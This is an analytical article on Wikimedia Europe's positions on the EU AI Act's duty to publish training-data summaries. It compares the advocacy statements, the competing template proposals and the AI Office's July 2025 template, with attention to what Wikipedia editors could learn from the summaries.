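# Wikimedia Europe and the AI Act's public summaries of training data

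## The disclosure duty and Wikimedia Europe's position in 2023

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a regulation of June 2024, obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task, and a provider is the company or other body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Wikimedia Europe, which lobbies in Brussels on behalf of Wikipedia and its sister projects, signed a joint statement on the duty in October 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law.

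### Wikimedia Europe and its allies

Wikimedia Europe is an association of the Wikimedia movement's European affiliates, such as Wikimedia Deutschland and Wikimedia France. The Wikimedia Foundation, a US non-profit, hosts Wikipedia. In *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels*, the association's policy director, Dimitrov (2025), describes its main task as monitoring EU legislation that would affect free knowledge and the Wikimedia projects. The association took legal form under Belgian law in January 2023, building on an older lobbying group, the Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU. By mid-2025 it had 31 member organisations and a staff of five, so its office was very small when it faced the AI Act in its first year.

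Wikimedia Europe has close ties to the other groups discussed here. One board seat belongs to an appointed member from the Wikimedia Foundation, and since 2025 another has belonged to a founder of the think tank Open Future, according to Open Future's *Alek Tarkowski joins the Board of Wikimedia Europe*. LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Europe* page, which presents EU lobbying data, lists Wikimedia as part of COMMUNIA, a network of activists, researchers and practitioners who campaign for the public domain. Creative Commons, the third signatory of the 2023 statement, is the non-profit behind the licences that Wikipedia uses. Despite these ties, COMMUNIA and Open Future papers can't be taken as Wikimedia Europe's view, because those groups wrote far more about training data than Wikimedia Europe did and in places asked for more.

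### Wikipedia as training data

*The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* (Luth, 2024) starts from the fact that nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how much Wikimedia content goes into their models. Luth works for Wikimedia Sverige, a member of Wikimedia Europe, and cites the Wikimedia Foundation's statement that every large language model trains on Wikipedia text. Wikipedia is one of the 22 sources in the Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used.

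Wikipedia's text is licensed under Creative Commons CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy and adapt it, including for profit, if they credit the source and release adapted versions under the same licence (the "share-alike" condition). The editors who wrote the text keep their copyright and do not transfer it to the Foundation.

It is unsettled whether these conditions bind an AI developer. Luth explains that a statutory exception to copyright takes precedence over a licence, and that the relevant EU exceptions do not require attribution. Where no exception applies and training involves reproducing or adapting the text, the licence conditions apply. Luth leaves open whether naming a source in the AI Act summary would then satisfy the attribution condition. The word "Wikipedia" on a provider's website would give little credit, since it identifies neither an article nor an author.

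Another concern has little to do with copyright. If people get Wikipedia's content from other services without learning where it came from, fewer of them visit the site and fewer become editors or donors. In the association's monthly report of about May 2025, its policy director, who signs as Dimi, wrote that Wikimedia cares about "the ability to trace sources" but is also "very sceptical of extending intellectual property rights". The 2023 statement already contains both attitudes.

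### The wording of the duty

Article 53(1)(d), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to write and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used to train its model, and to follow the AI Office's template. The article does not specify what purpose the detail must serve.

Recital 107 of the AI Act gives some guidance on what the summary should contain, though recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" exercise and enforce their rights. The recital's example is a list of the main datasets, such as large databases, and a narrative account of the other sources. The summary should also take "due account" of the need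 to protect providers' trade secrets and confidential business information.

The disclosure duty involves two tensions, the first between breadth and detail. If a provider trained on Wikipedia, a licensed photo archive and a crawl of five million websites, a three-line summary could be comprehensive, but a newspaper could not tell from it whether its own site was in the crawl. If copyright holders are supposed to use the summary to enforce their rights, they must be able to find their own material in it, which seems to require more detail than the recital's own example gives.

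The other tension is between outsiders' interest in detail and providers' trade secrets. The word "including" implies that copyright holders are only one group with legitimate interests, but the recital names no others. Researchers looking for bias are plausibly another. Competitors would like to know which sources a company chose, so much of the detail that helps outsiders also harms the provider. Taking "due account" of trade secrets does not mean that they always prevail, but the recital has no rule for weighing them against outsiders' interests.

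Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has published its summary and adopted a copyright policy, but does not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. Anyone who suspects that a company misused a particular work therefore has to pursue the matter themselves, and the summary may be the only public evidence they have at the start.

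### Text and data mining, and the opt-out

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market has two exceptions that allow copying for automated analysis, which it calls text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works unless the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving the right. For online content, the opt-out should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to crawlers on a website. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work.

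The signatories of the 2023 statement assumed that these exceptions cover AI training, but others did not, and the dispute has continued. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) welcomed the European Parliament's acceptance, in a non-binding report, that the exceptions apply. A text from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU), urges states to declare that they do not apply.

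Publishers can easily opt out, but they have trouble checking whether the opt-out is respected. Their server logs show that a crawler visited, but not whether the copy ended up in a training set or whether the developer obtained the same article from somebody else's dataset. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog during the negotiations, pointed out that the opt-out depends heavily on public access to training datasets, and traced the calls for transparency to that weakness. Wikimedia Europe has been milder in its criticism. Dimi and Michele (2024), the policy staff who sign the monthly report, remarked that the mechanism "doesn't always seem to work smoothly".

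This system fits Wikipedia badly because the right to opt out belongs to individual editors, as rightsholders, while the Foundation controls the servers where a site-wide signal would go. Luth considers it an open question how far the community could act together. If nobody has opted out and Article 4 applies, an editor who finds Wikipedia in a summary learns something about the training data but gains no legal claim. Disclosure therefore mostly helps Wikimedians know and show where a model's material came from, while enforcement matters more to publishers and picture agencies.

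### The joint statement of 23 October 2023

The disclosure duty came from the European Parliament. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023). That position required a summary only of "the use of copyrighted training data", according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise* (2023). Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues.

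COMMUNIA, Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe signed COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), which appeared the day before one of those meetings. Wikimedia Europe probably did not draft it, since Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the text as a collaboration between Creative Commons and COMMUNIA that other organisations then signed. The association's Dimi and Michele report from about the same week has no section on the AI Act, and the Act was not among the three files Dimitrov listed as those he worked on most that autumn. A month later, Dimi and Michele explained this by saying that Wikimedia develops no foundation models (then the usual term for general-purpose models), so it was "a participant in the conversation" and expected no direct effects. The signature counts as endorsement, but it would be a stretch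 to infer a detailed position from it.

The statement's broadest demand is for transparency about all training data, whether or not copyright protects it. COMMUNIA later gave the practical reason that developers would otherwise first have to work out which of their materials are copyrightable. The Parliament's narrower version would have covered Wikipedia's text, which is in copyright, but could well have left out Wikidata, the sister project for structured data, which waives its rights under CC0.

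The signatories also wanted to keep the text and data mining exceptions as they were, because these "strike the right balance" between rightsholders and researchers or innovators. This is consistent with the call for openness, because the opt-out is a creator's main means of control under Article 4, so anyone who defends the article has reason to want opt-outs that people can verify. COMMUNIA made this connection in its introduction to the statement.

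The signatories added that developers should not have to "literally list out every item in the training content", but did not specify what level of detail would be enough. They called such a list impractical, which is fair for datasets with billions of entries, and unnecessary for checking opt-outs. They gave no argument for the second claim, which is true only for some opt-outs. If the opt-out belongs to a website, a list of domains is enough, because the owner only needs to know whether the developer crawled that domain. But a photographer's objection may cover a picture wherever it appears, including on dozens of sites run by other people, and a list of domains will not show whether a copy went into the training set.

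Wikimedia Europe's position was a middle one at the time. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* that copyright provisions had no place in the AI Act. That November, Agence Europe reported that about fifteen organisations of journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters wanted companies to have to prove that they had trained their AI lawfully. Calls for an itemised list have also continued. In a later report, the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs asked for one covering every protected work, according to Baker Botts' *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright*.

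The statement is least consistent on exemptions. The signatories ask for lighter burdens on small companies, non-commercial developers and "models developed using FOSS" (free and open-source software), for fear that heavy duties would leave AI development to a few rich firms. Lighter duties are easy to defend when they depend on a developer's size, but harder when they depend on a licence. Read literally, the FOSS wording covers almost every model, since almost everyone trains with open-source tools. If it means models that developers release openly, it would also have helped Meta, which released Llama 2 with barely any information about its training data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) complained of several such releases. The demands are compatible if "lighter" means that everyone must publish a summary but some can publish a shorter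 one, though the signatories did not say this.

Finally, they asked lawmakers to clarify the duty and asked for an "independent and accountable entity", such as the future AI Office, to work out the process. Each request makes the other less pressing, since lawmakers need not settle whatever they leave to the Office. The Office is part of the Commission, so it is independent of the companies it supervises but hardly independent of politics.

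### COMMUNIA's more concrete request

Two weeks later, in November 2023, COMMUNIA separately supplied much of the detail missing from the joint statement. It called for lawmakers to replace the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary", which it thought vague enough to cause legal uncertainty for everyone. It wanted developers instead to explain their copyright compliance policy and publish two lists, one of the websites and other sources from which they took training data and one of the machine-readable opt-out protocols they had obeyed.

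Together, the lists would help publishers check whether developers had respected their blocks on AI crawlers. If a news site used a protocol on the developer's list and its domain still appears among the sources, the publisher can ask the developer why it copied the site. If the protocol is missing from the list, the publisher knows why the block failed. However, COMMUNIA did not ask for crawl dates, and without them a developer can answer that it copied the site before the block went up. The lists also do not help the photographer. Wikimedia Europe's name does not appear on the request, which a regulator could have turned into a form despite these gaps.

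### What the Act adopted

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The signatories got the scope they wanted, as the duty covers "the content used for training" and is not limited to copyrighted works. The exceptions also survived, since Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. The AI Office got the job of writing the template.

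Wikimedia Europe opposed an item-by-item list of training data, and the recital mostly reflects that position. It favours naming the main collections, but this is guidance and does not prohibit a more detailed list. A French government task force, CSPLA (2024), concluded that the text does not rule out a list of protected works.

The signatories did not get the exemptions they wanted, at least for the summary. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the two documentation duties in points (a) and (b), but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The article has no exemption for small or non-commercial providers. Given the Llama 2 problem, this is arguably a better result for transparency than what the signatories requested.

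A less noticed loss concerned copyright policies. The joint statement had welcomed a proposal that developers disclose these policies, and COMMUNIA wanted the list of protocols made public. The final Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to "put in place" a policy but not to publish it. The article also omits COMMUNIA's list of websites and keeps the phrase COMMUNIA wanted to replace.

Working from leaked drafts, COMMUNIA nonetheless found "a good balance between what is technically feasible and what is legally necessary", and hoped that an official template would resolve the vagueness. It still wanted conditional access to non-public datasets through a data trust, an intermediary that would let outsiders confirm legal compliance. In the leaked recital it quoted, the summary was to be "comprehensive", whereas the published text has "generally comprehensive". Open Future was much more critical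 in March 2024 and saw no "meaningful obligations for training data transparency" in the Act overall. Because the Act left so much to the template, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation drafted their own version, the blueprint, in June 2024, more than a year before the official template appeared.

Wikimedia Europe commented briefly on the deal in its monthly report from about the end of February 2024. Dimi and Michele told readers that providers would have to summarise the copyrighted works in their training data, including works under free licences, and that readers should be glad "that's the only place copyright gets dropped in the file". Both statements are slightly inaccurate. The duty covers all training content, as the association had advocated four months earlier, and copyright also appears in the policy duty of Article 53(1)(c). The report was an informal digest for volunteers, not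 a legal opinion. Still, Dimi and Michele were relieved that so little about copyright had got into the Act, and they did not discuss how detailed a summary should be.

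## Proposals for the template, 2024 to mid-2025

The AI Act left the summaries' level of detail to the AI Office's template, so the debate turned to the template. Over the following year, allies of Wikimedia Europe drafted a template for many kinds of readers, a French task force drafted one for copyright holders, and the AI Office presented its own outline. Wikimedia Europe is not known to have proposed a template, but in spring 2025 it commented briefly on one idea, a requirement to list book numbers.

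### Who should benefit from the summary

The Act's recital names only copyright holders among the "parties with legitimate interests". *Sufficiently detailed?*, a June 2024 policy brief by Warso, Gahntz and Keller from Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation (the non-profit behind the Firefox browser), aims to name the others. Each group needs different information, so including more groups makes the template longer.

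Copyright holders need to check that developers met the conditions of the Article 4 exception, which are lawful access and respect for opt-outs. The brief's privacy argument starts from data protection law, which lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them. They can't use those rights against a developer without knowing that it has their data. Providers might object that no harm arises as long as the model never outputs personal data, but the brief responds that models sometimes memorise and reproduce their training data, and that under European human rights case law merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with it.

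Researchers cannot replicate an experiment or check a company's claims about a model without knowing the training data. Bias in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it, so the companies building those products need to know what to test for. People who suffer discrimination as a result need evidence for a complaint. Consumer organisations could use the summaries to warn people about a model's limits. On competition, the brief argues that secrecy favours incumbents, who can strike preferential deals with publishers while smaller firms struggle to find good data.

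The recital says the summary should help people "exercise and enforce their rights", so it fits some of these interests better than others. A novelist has such rights, and so does someone whose address is in a dataset. A start-up curious about a rival's sources has a much weaker claim. Warso and colleagues concede that the right to science does not oblige companies to share training data.

### The trade-secret objection

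The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, wanted providers' trade secrets protected "at all costs". The policy brief had said only that secrecy should not be a blanket excuse. Warso and Gahntz replied more fully in December 2024 in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*.

They would put two questions to a provider about each category of information. The first is whether it is a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, it must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Datasets that anyone can download arguably fail this test, and a short description of secret data may have little commercial value even when the data is worth a lot. The second question, for information that passes the test, is whether a public interest outweighs the secrecy. The directive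 leaves room for EU law to require disclosure on that ground.

The directive weakens the point about public datasets, because it also protects information that is secret in "the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A provider can therefore reply that its selection of websites is secret even though each website is public. Open Future's competition argument supports that reply, since if start-ups could find good data by reading the list, its secrecy gives it commercial value. The case for a detailed summary then rests mostly on the public interest. That basis is fairly strong, because the Act itself requires a public summary, but it doesn't establish how much detail the AI Office should require.

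### The blueprint, version 2.0

The brief came with a draft form, the blueprint, which Warso, Gahntz and Keller revised that September in *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024). A provider would first give the total number of works, tokens (the fragments into which developers cut text) and datasets in its training data, and the datasets' size in gigabytes. It would also explain how it split the text into tokens, since token counts are otherwise hard to compare.

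Next comes a list of every dataset. For each one the provider gives the name, a link if there is one, the owner or compiler, the size and the share of the total. It also states the subject, the languages, the modality (text, image, audio and so on) and any specific purpose, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Then it says where the data in each dataset came from:

- For scraped websites, it names its crawlers, explains how they chose pages and links, and lists the top domains.
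- For public repositories, it gives the source and any licence.
- For licensed works and proprietary databases, it gives the source and the licence, and says whether the deal is exclusive.
- For data from its own users, it names the products that they used.
- For synthetic data, meaning data that the provider generated artificially, it describes the method and the dates.

Each source also needs a date range and, where relevant, an account of how the provider complied with copyright law, including opt-outs. If there is personal data, the provider states its legal basis for using it.

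A short part on diversity covers the steps providers took to make the data representative, with estimates, where feasible, of characteristics such as regional or linguistic shares. In the long last part, on processing, providers would describe how and why they filtered data in or out, how they sampled it, and how this changed the result. They would also explain how they anonymised personal data, or justify not doing so, and how they recruited any crowd workers who labelled the data. Warso and Gahntz defend this part by arguing that filtering can change a dataset's composition so much that a list of sources alone would mislead.

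For scraped websites, providers must list and weight the "top 5 percent or 100 000 domains by data modality", so text, images and video each get their own list. The proposal doesn't specify which limit prevails. Five percent gives the shorter list for crawls of fewer than two million domains, and 100,000 does for larger ones. A provider free to choose would presumably take the shorter list, making 100,000 domains the maximum for each modality.

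For example, FineWeb, a public dataset of web text from 2024, draws on 4 million domains. Five percent of them would be 200,000 names, but the other limit would cut the list to 100,000. According to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a commentary by one of the blueprint's contributors, the top 10,000 domains supply 28 percent of FineWeb's pages. A researcher could therefore learn a lot from the list about the kind of text in the dataset. But it would leave out 3.9 million domains, so the owner of a small local news site would probably learn nothing from it.

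Version 2.0 kept the domain rule from version 1 but changed much else. The most useful change is that providers have to give sources for each dataset, including the parts of a composite one, whereas version 1 let them describe the sources of the training data as a whole. Otherwise a provider could name one large composite dataset and say little about what is in it. Version 2.0 also adds the names of crawlers and separate entries for licensed works and synthetic data. It drops questions on ethical review and on intermediaries who helped to acquire the data, and limits a question about the legal basis for collecting data to personal data. The preface attributes the revision to feedback from stakeholders and a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society, but does not explain individual changes.

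COMMUNIA (2024) gave the AI Office similar advice that month, asking for a weighted list of top domains and the names of licensors. It also wanted each provider to publish the date training began, as the cut-off after which new opt-outs would no longer affect that model. COMMUNIA's 2023 request did not ask for crawl dates, and the cut-off date partly fills that gap. But if a crawl ran from January to June and a newspaper blocked the crawler in March, a date range won't show whether the newspaper's pages were copied before or after the block.

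### The French proposal

Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) wrote *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* with rightsholders in mind. Their task force belonged to the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright, and it dealt only with copyright. Publishers, collecting societies and film and music companies dominate the list of contributors, which also includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Open Future. The report was meant to inform France's position in Brussels, but only its authors are responsible for its content.

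Under the proposal, providers should publish the ingredients but not the recipe. For content that is neither in the public domain nor under a free licence, the ingredients include every harvested URL with its date, plus identifiers such as ISBNs where these exist. The proposal rejects the objection that such a list would be too long, on the grounds that companies that build models with billions of parameters can also list billions of URLs. Filtering and tokenisation count as the recipe and stay secret. The list may therefore include pages that the provider later filtered out, which the provider would have to show if a rightsholder complained.

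This depends on an unusual reading of the word "summary", in which a provider may leave out techniques but not content. The recital's phrase "generally comprehensive in its scope" partly supports this reading. Its example of naming the main datasets weighs against it, and the only answer available is that the example doesn't limit what a summary must include.

They are more protective of secrets about licensing deals than Open Future is. They would have a provider disclose whether it has such deals and in which sector, but generally not with whom.

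The rules are lighter for freely licensed content, requiring domain names instead of URLs. Wikipedia could therefore appear as a single domain, which is little use to anyone trying to trace particular articles. However, if it is unclear whether a free licence permits the use, the provider must apply the stricter rules, and the effect of Wikipedia's licence on AI training is unsettled. Wikimedians also had another reason to feel overlooked in Paris. In March 2025, as Dimi and Michele reported, Wikimédia France protested in an open letter because the culture ministry was holding a roundtable on AI and copyright with only collecting societies.

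### The AI Office's first outline

On 17 January 2025 the AI Office presented its preliminary ideas for the template to a working group on the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers then being drafted. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025) uses the French metaphor of ingredients and a secret recipe, but lists far fewer items for providers to disclose. Its three parts cover general information, data sources and some aspects of processing.

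| | Warso and colleagues, version 2.0 | Bensamoun and colleagues | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | Top 5 percent or 100,000 domains per modality | Every URL with its date; domains for open content | Top 10 percent of domains per modality |
| Datasets named | All, with their share of the total | All, with identifiers where available | Those above 5 percent of their category |
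| Licensed works | Source, licence, exclusivity | Whether deals exist, and in which sector | Total size per modality |
| Processing | Filters, sampling, labelling, anonymisation | Copyright compliance | Opt-outs, removal of unwanted content |
| In neither of the others | Recruitment of crowd workers | Individual URLs | Checklist of genres, such as news or music |

For large crawls, the AI Office's domain rule was stricter than the blueprint's. Developers would list the top 10 percent of domains, with no upper limit, which for FineWeb means 400,000. Small and medium-sized firms would list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, "whichever is lower", unless their model posed systemic risks. For FineWeb, the limit would be 1,000 domains, which supply 13 percent of the pages.

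The outline would have required less disclosure about datasets than the blueprint. Suppose a provider never crawled Wikipedia but took its text from a ready-made collection that makes up 2 percent of the provider's public datasets. Under the outline, the provider would not have to name the collection, which falls below the threshold, or list Wikipedia among the domains it crawled. The blueprint would have required disclosure in this case.

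By then, the AI Office had received about 430 responses to a consultation that ran from 30 July to 18 September 2024. Providers warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities and harm their competitive position. They opposed disclosing individual works or URLs, exact percentages, specific data-treatment processes, model architecture and legal advice. Rightsholders and NGOs, which the AI Office grouped together, wanted providers to disclose each work. Some providers had also told the French task force that naming the main datasets was enough and that URLs were trade secrets. Bensamoun and colleagues answered that it is hard to claim secrecy for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

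The outline met many of the providers' objections by requiring domains instead of URLs and only a limited account of processing. But providers would still have to give the amount of data in each category, so readers could work out roughly how much of the text came from crawling and how much from licences.

Participants had until 31 January to reply in at most 500 words. The European Commission scheduled adoption for the second quarter of 2025, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Warso and a Commission official were still due to debate what "sufficiently detailed" means at a data protection conference on 22 May, in a panel listed in CPDP's *When Is a Summary of Data Used to Train GPAI Sufficiently Detailed?*

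### Book numbers and Wikimedia Europe's reply

In a note of 7 May, Council of the EU's *The value of the Culture and creative sectors* (2025), Italy, Portugal and Spain called for mandatory identifiers in the summaries "such as ISBN or ISRC", which number books and recordings respectively. Hungary joined the call and France supported it orally at a ministers' meeting the following week, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025). The ministers took note of it.

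Unlike domain lists, identifiers would let a novelist look up a book by its number, whichever website the copy came from. But most web content, including blog posts and Wikipedia articles, has no such number, and a pirated copy of a book may have lost its number. The French task force had asked for identifiers only where they were available, but the three governments made them mandatory without saying what a provider should do when there are none.

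Dimi discussed the idea in Wikimedia Europe's report for May 2025 and described the AI Act's existing duty to publish information about sources as "vague". The association wanted to trace sources, and was sceptical of intellectual property rights and "related requirements that make sharing knowledge harder". It also worried that AI models would invent citations, including ISBNs.

The list of concerns neither supports nor opposes the proposal. The worry about invented citations is reasonable for an encyclopedia that depends on references, but it has little to do with the summaries, because a model could still make up ISBNs even if its provider correctly listed every one in the training data. The other two concerns conflict, and Dimi did not say which should take priority. The association also did not say what would make the duty less vague.

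A month earlier Dimi had given a likely reason for this caution. Many Wikimedia groups were working on AI, and officials and partners kept asking about it, but the movement lacked "a coherent and shared view". On its web page, Wikimedia Europe likewise described its challenge for 2025 as turning "loose threads" on AI into a coherent strategy. Its small staff could hardly argue for a particular threshold on behalf of member organisations that had not agreed on the basics.

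No known record shows that Wikimedia Europe answered the AI Office's consultation or contributed to the blueprint. Its web page mentions "a lot of discussions and consultation related to AI" without naming this one. Its monthly reports from October 2024 to May 2025 mention submissions on other matters, such as geo-blocking, but none on the template. Dimi and Michele covered an AI Office workshop with providers in October and a planned study of an opt-out registry in January, but neither report discussed the template. The consultation had closed before the October report, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that Wikimedia Europe did not respond. Warso and colleagues thank sixteen people for feedback on the blueprint, none of whom was on Wikimedia Europe's staff or board in 2025, but do not name their workshop's participants.

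## The AI Office's template of July 2025 and the verdicts on it

The European Commission published the official template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The template and a notice explaining it make up the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the notice, the Commission names readers besides copyright holders: people whose personal data a company may hold, consumers, researchers, and firms that build products on a model.

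### General information

A provider first identifies itself, the model and the date it placed the model on the EU market. It then ticks the modalities in its training data and picks a size band for each.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million images | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
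| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are so wide that two models in the middle band for text could differ ten-thousandfold in how much text they were trained on. For text, a provider may instead give an approximate size in another unit. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

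Unlike the AI Office's January outline, the final template asks only for totals across all sources, so readers can't compare how much data came from crawling with how much came from licences. The Commission did not ask for the exact mix because it wanted to protect commercially sensitive information about how providers assemble their data.

### Data sources

The level of detail required in the second part depends on the data's source, and is fairly high for public datasets. A provider must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data the provider used in any one modality. At most 33 datasets can pass that threshold in each modality, and the provider describes the rest in general terms.

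The template requires the least disclosure for licensed data. A provider that has bought licences from rightsholders or their representatives ticks "yes" and marks the modalities, without naming a licensor or giving an amount. The European Commission justifies this by pointing out that the rightsholders are parties to the deals. That justification works well for publishers, but less well for journalists whose publishers sold the archive, and it doesn't help researchers. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the provider names the main ones if they are publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.

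A provider that scraped websites itself must name its crawlers and explain their purpose and how they responded to paywalls and opt-out signals. It must also give the first and last months of collection, describe the kinds of site scraped, and list the top 10 percent of domains by the size of the content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms need only list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The January outline excluded small firms from this lower requirement if their models posed systemic risks, but the final template has no such exception.

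The domain list has a large gap because it covers only domains crawled by the provider or on its behalf, and the template treats Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets. A provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore name the archive and list no domains.

Owners of unlisted websites can ask the provider whether it scraped them and used the content for training. The Commission recommends that providers answer in good faith, but they don't have to.

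Providers must also disclose whether they trained on users' conversations with their AI models or on data from their other services, such as e-mail or social media, and describe those services. They name the models that generated any synthetic data if those models are on the market. If a provider used an unreleased model, it may have to describe what that model was trained on, which makes it harder to hide a source by training another model on it and using that model's output. The last field covers all other data, including digitised paper documents and data that people labelled for the provider.

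### Processing

In the short third part, providers describe how they respected opt-outs and state which opt-out protocols they or their dataset suppliers followed. COMMUNIA had asked for a list of those protocols in 2023 and got that half of its request almost in full. Providers also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The template omits most of the blueprint's questions about filtering, sampling and anonymisation, but providers can answer them in an optional field.

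### Dates, updates and fines

The duty applies to any model that a provider places on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. The provider must publish the summary on its website by the time of release and include it wherever it distributes the model. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. If they no longer have some of the information, or could retrieve it only with disproportionate effort, they may leave gaps but must state and justify them.

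A provider that keeps training a model on new data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes its content. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data it added and names the original model.

The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported the next day that the Office's powers had taken effect on schedule. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly.

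### What Wikipedia's editors could learn

Wikipedia's text can reach a model by several routes, and what the summary reveals depends on which one the provider used.

A ready-made Wikipedia dataset counts as a public dataset, so a provider that downloads one must name it only if it meets the 3 percent threshold. If the dataset contains 20 billion tokens, a small developer with 200 billion tokens of public text would have to name it, because it makes up 10 percent of the total. A large developer with 5 trillion tokens would not, because it makes up only 0.4 percent. The rule therefore tends to hide the use of Wikipedia in the largest models. Size is also a poor guide to importance, since a developer can train on a small, well-written dataset several times.

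If a provider gets Wikipedia text from a web crawl such as Common Crawl, the summary will probably name the crawl. Editors can then look up whether the crawl contains Wikipedia pages, but not whether the provider kept them. A provider that used part of a large dataset only has to explain its "general approach" to choosing that part.

Direct scraping is the most visible route. Wikipedia is so big that its domain would almost certainly be in the top 10 percent. But under the template, providers give domain names in the form "example.com", so every language edition would be listed as wikipedia.org. An editor of the Estonian Wikipedia could not tell from the summary whether the crawler had visited that edition.

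The Wikimedia Foundation also sells companies Wikimedia Enterprise, a high-volume feed of the projects' content, and it is unclear where this belongs in the form. The section on licensed data is for deals with rightsholders or their representatives, but the editors hold the copyright and the Foundation charges for the service. If a provider reported the feed there anyway, readers would see only a tick next to "text". A provider that reported it under other private datasets would have to name the feed if it was publicly known and among the main datasets of that kind.

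None of these routes shows how much Wikipedia text the provider used or which version of an article. The form also has no field for attribution, so a provider can complete it without saying whether or how it gives editors the credit that Wikipedia's licence requires.

The mandatory fields also leave out material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is trained on it. A provider therefore does not have to disclose that its chatbot retrieves and paraphrases Wikipedia articles, even though this may keep readers away from the site.

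### The top 10 percent of domains

The final template asks for the top 10 percent of all domain names "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which is much harder to interpret than the January outline's separate list for each modality.

Suppose a provider scraped 1,000,000 domains for text, 20,000 for images and 1,000 for video, with no overlap. Listing a tenth of the domains for each type separately would give 100,000, 2,000 and 100 names, or 102,100 in all. Listing a tenth of all 1,021,000 domains together would also give 102,100 names, but they could be very different ones.

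Images and video take up far more storage than text, so if the provider ranked the pooled domains by file size, all 21,000 image and video sites could make the list, leaving 81,100 places for text sites. If it ranked them by text tokens, the image and video sites might score close to zero, and text sites could take all 102,100 places.

The owner of the 90,000th-largest text site would then appear on the separate list and the token ranking, but not on the ranking by file size. The owner of the 15,000th-largest image site would appear only on the ranking by file size. Both pooled rankings fit poorly with the word "representative", which the Commission doesn't define, because the ranking by file size favours image and video sites and the token ranking drops them. A small firm with the same crawl would list only 1,000 names, and the template doesn't specify how to divide them among text, images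 and video.

### Open Future's verdict

Warso, a co-author of the blueprint, gave Open Future's verdict on 30 July in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). She claims credit for three features of the official template. The notice recognises the range of interests that the policy brief had set out, the summary covers every stage of training, and the form sorts data sources much as the blueprint did. The similarities are real, but many others also advised the AI Office, which doesn't say whose advice it took.

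Warso complains that the Office kept the framework but "watered down" the detail. Wide bands replaced exact sizes, general descriptions replaced technical information about processing, and developers had to disclose almost nothing about licensed data. A company could write that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms" against illegal content and still technically comply. Researchers studying gender bias could not find out whether a developer had filtered its data for balance. Warso blames industry lobbying and a wider desire in Brussels for simpler rules.

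She also objects to the domain rule, because she fears that text sites would crowd out the sources of images and video. She wants a separate top 10 percent for each modality. As the example shows, image and video sites could also crowd out text sites, which if anything strengthens the case for separate lists. She doesn't mention that the official rule, which has no upper limit for large firms, can produce more names than her proposal. But the blueprint's list was weighted, so readers would have seen how much each site contributed.

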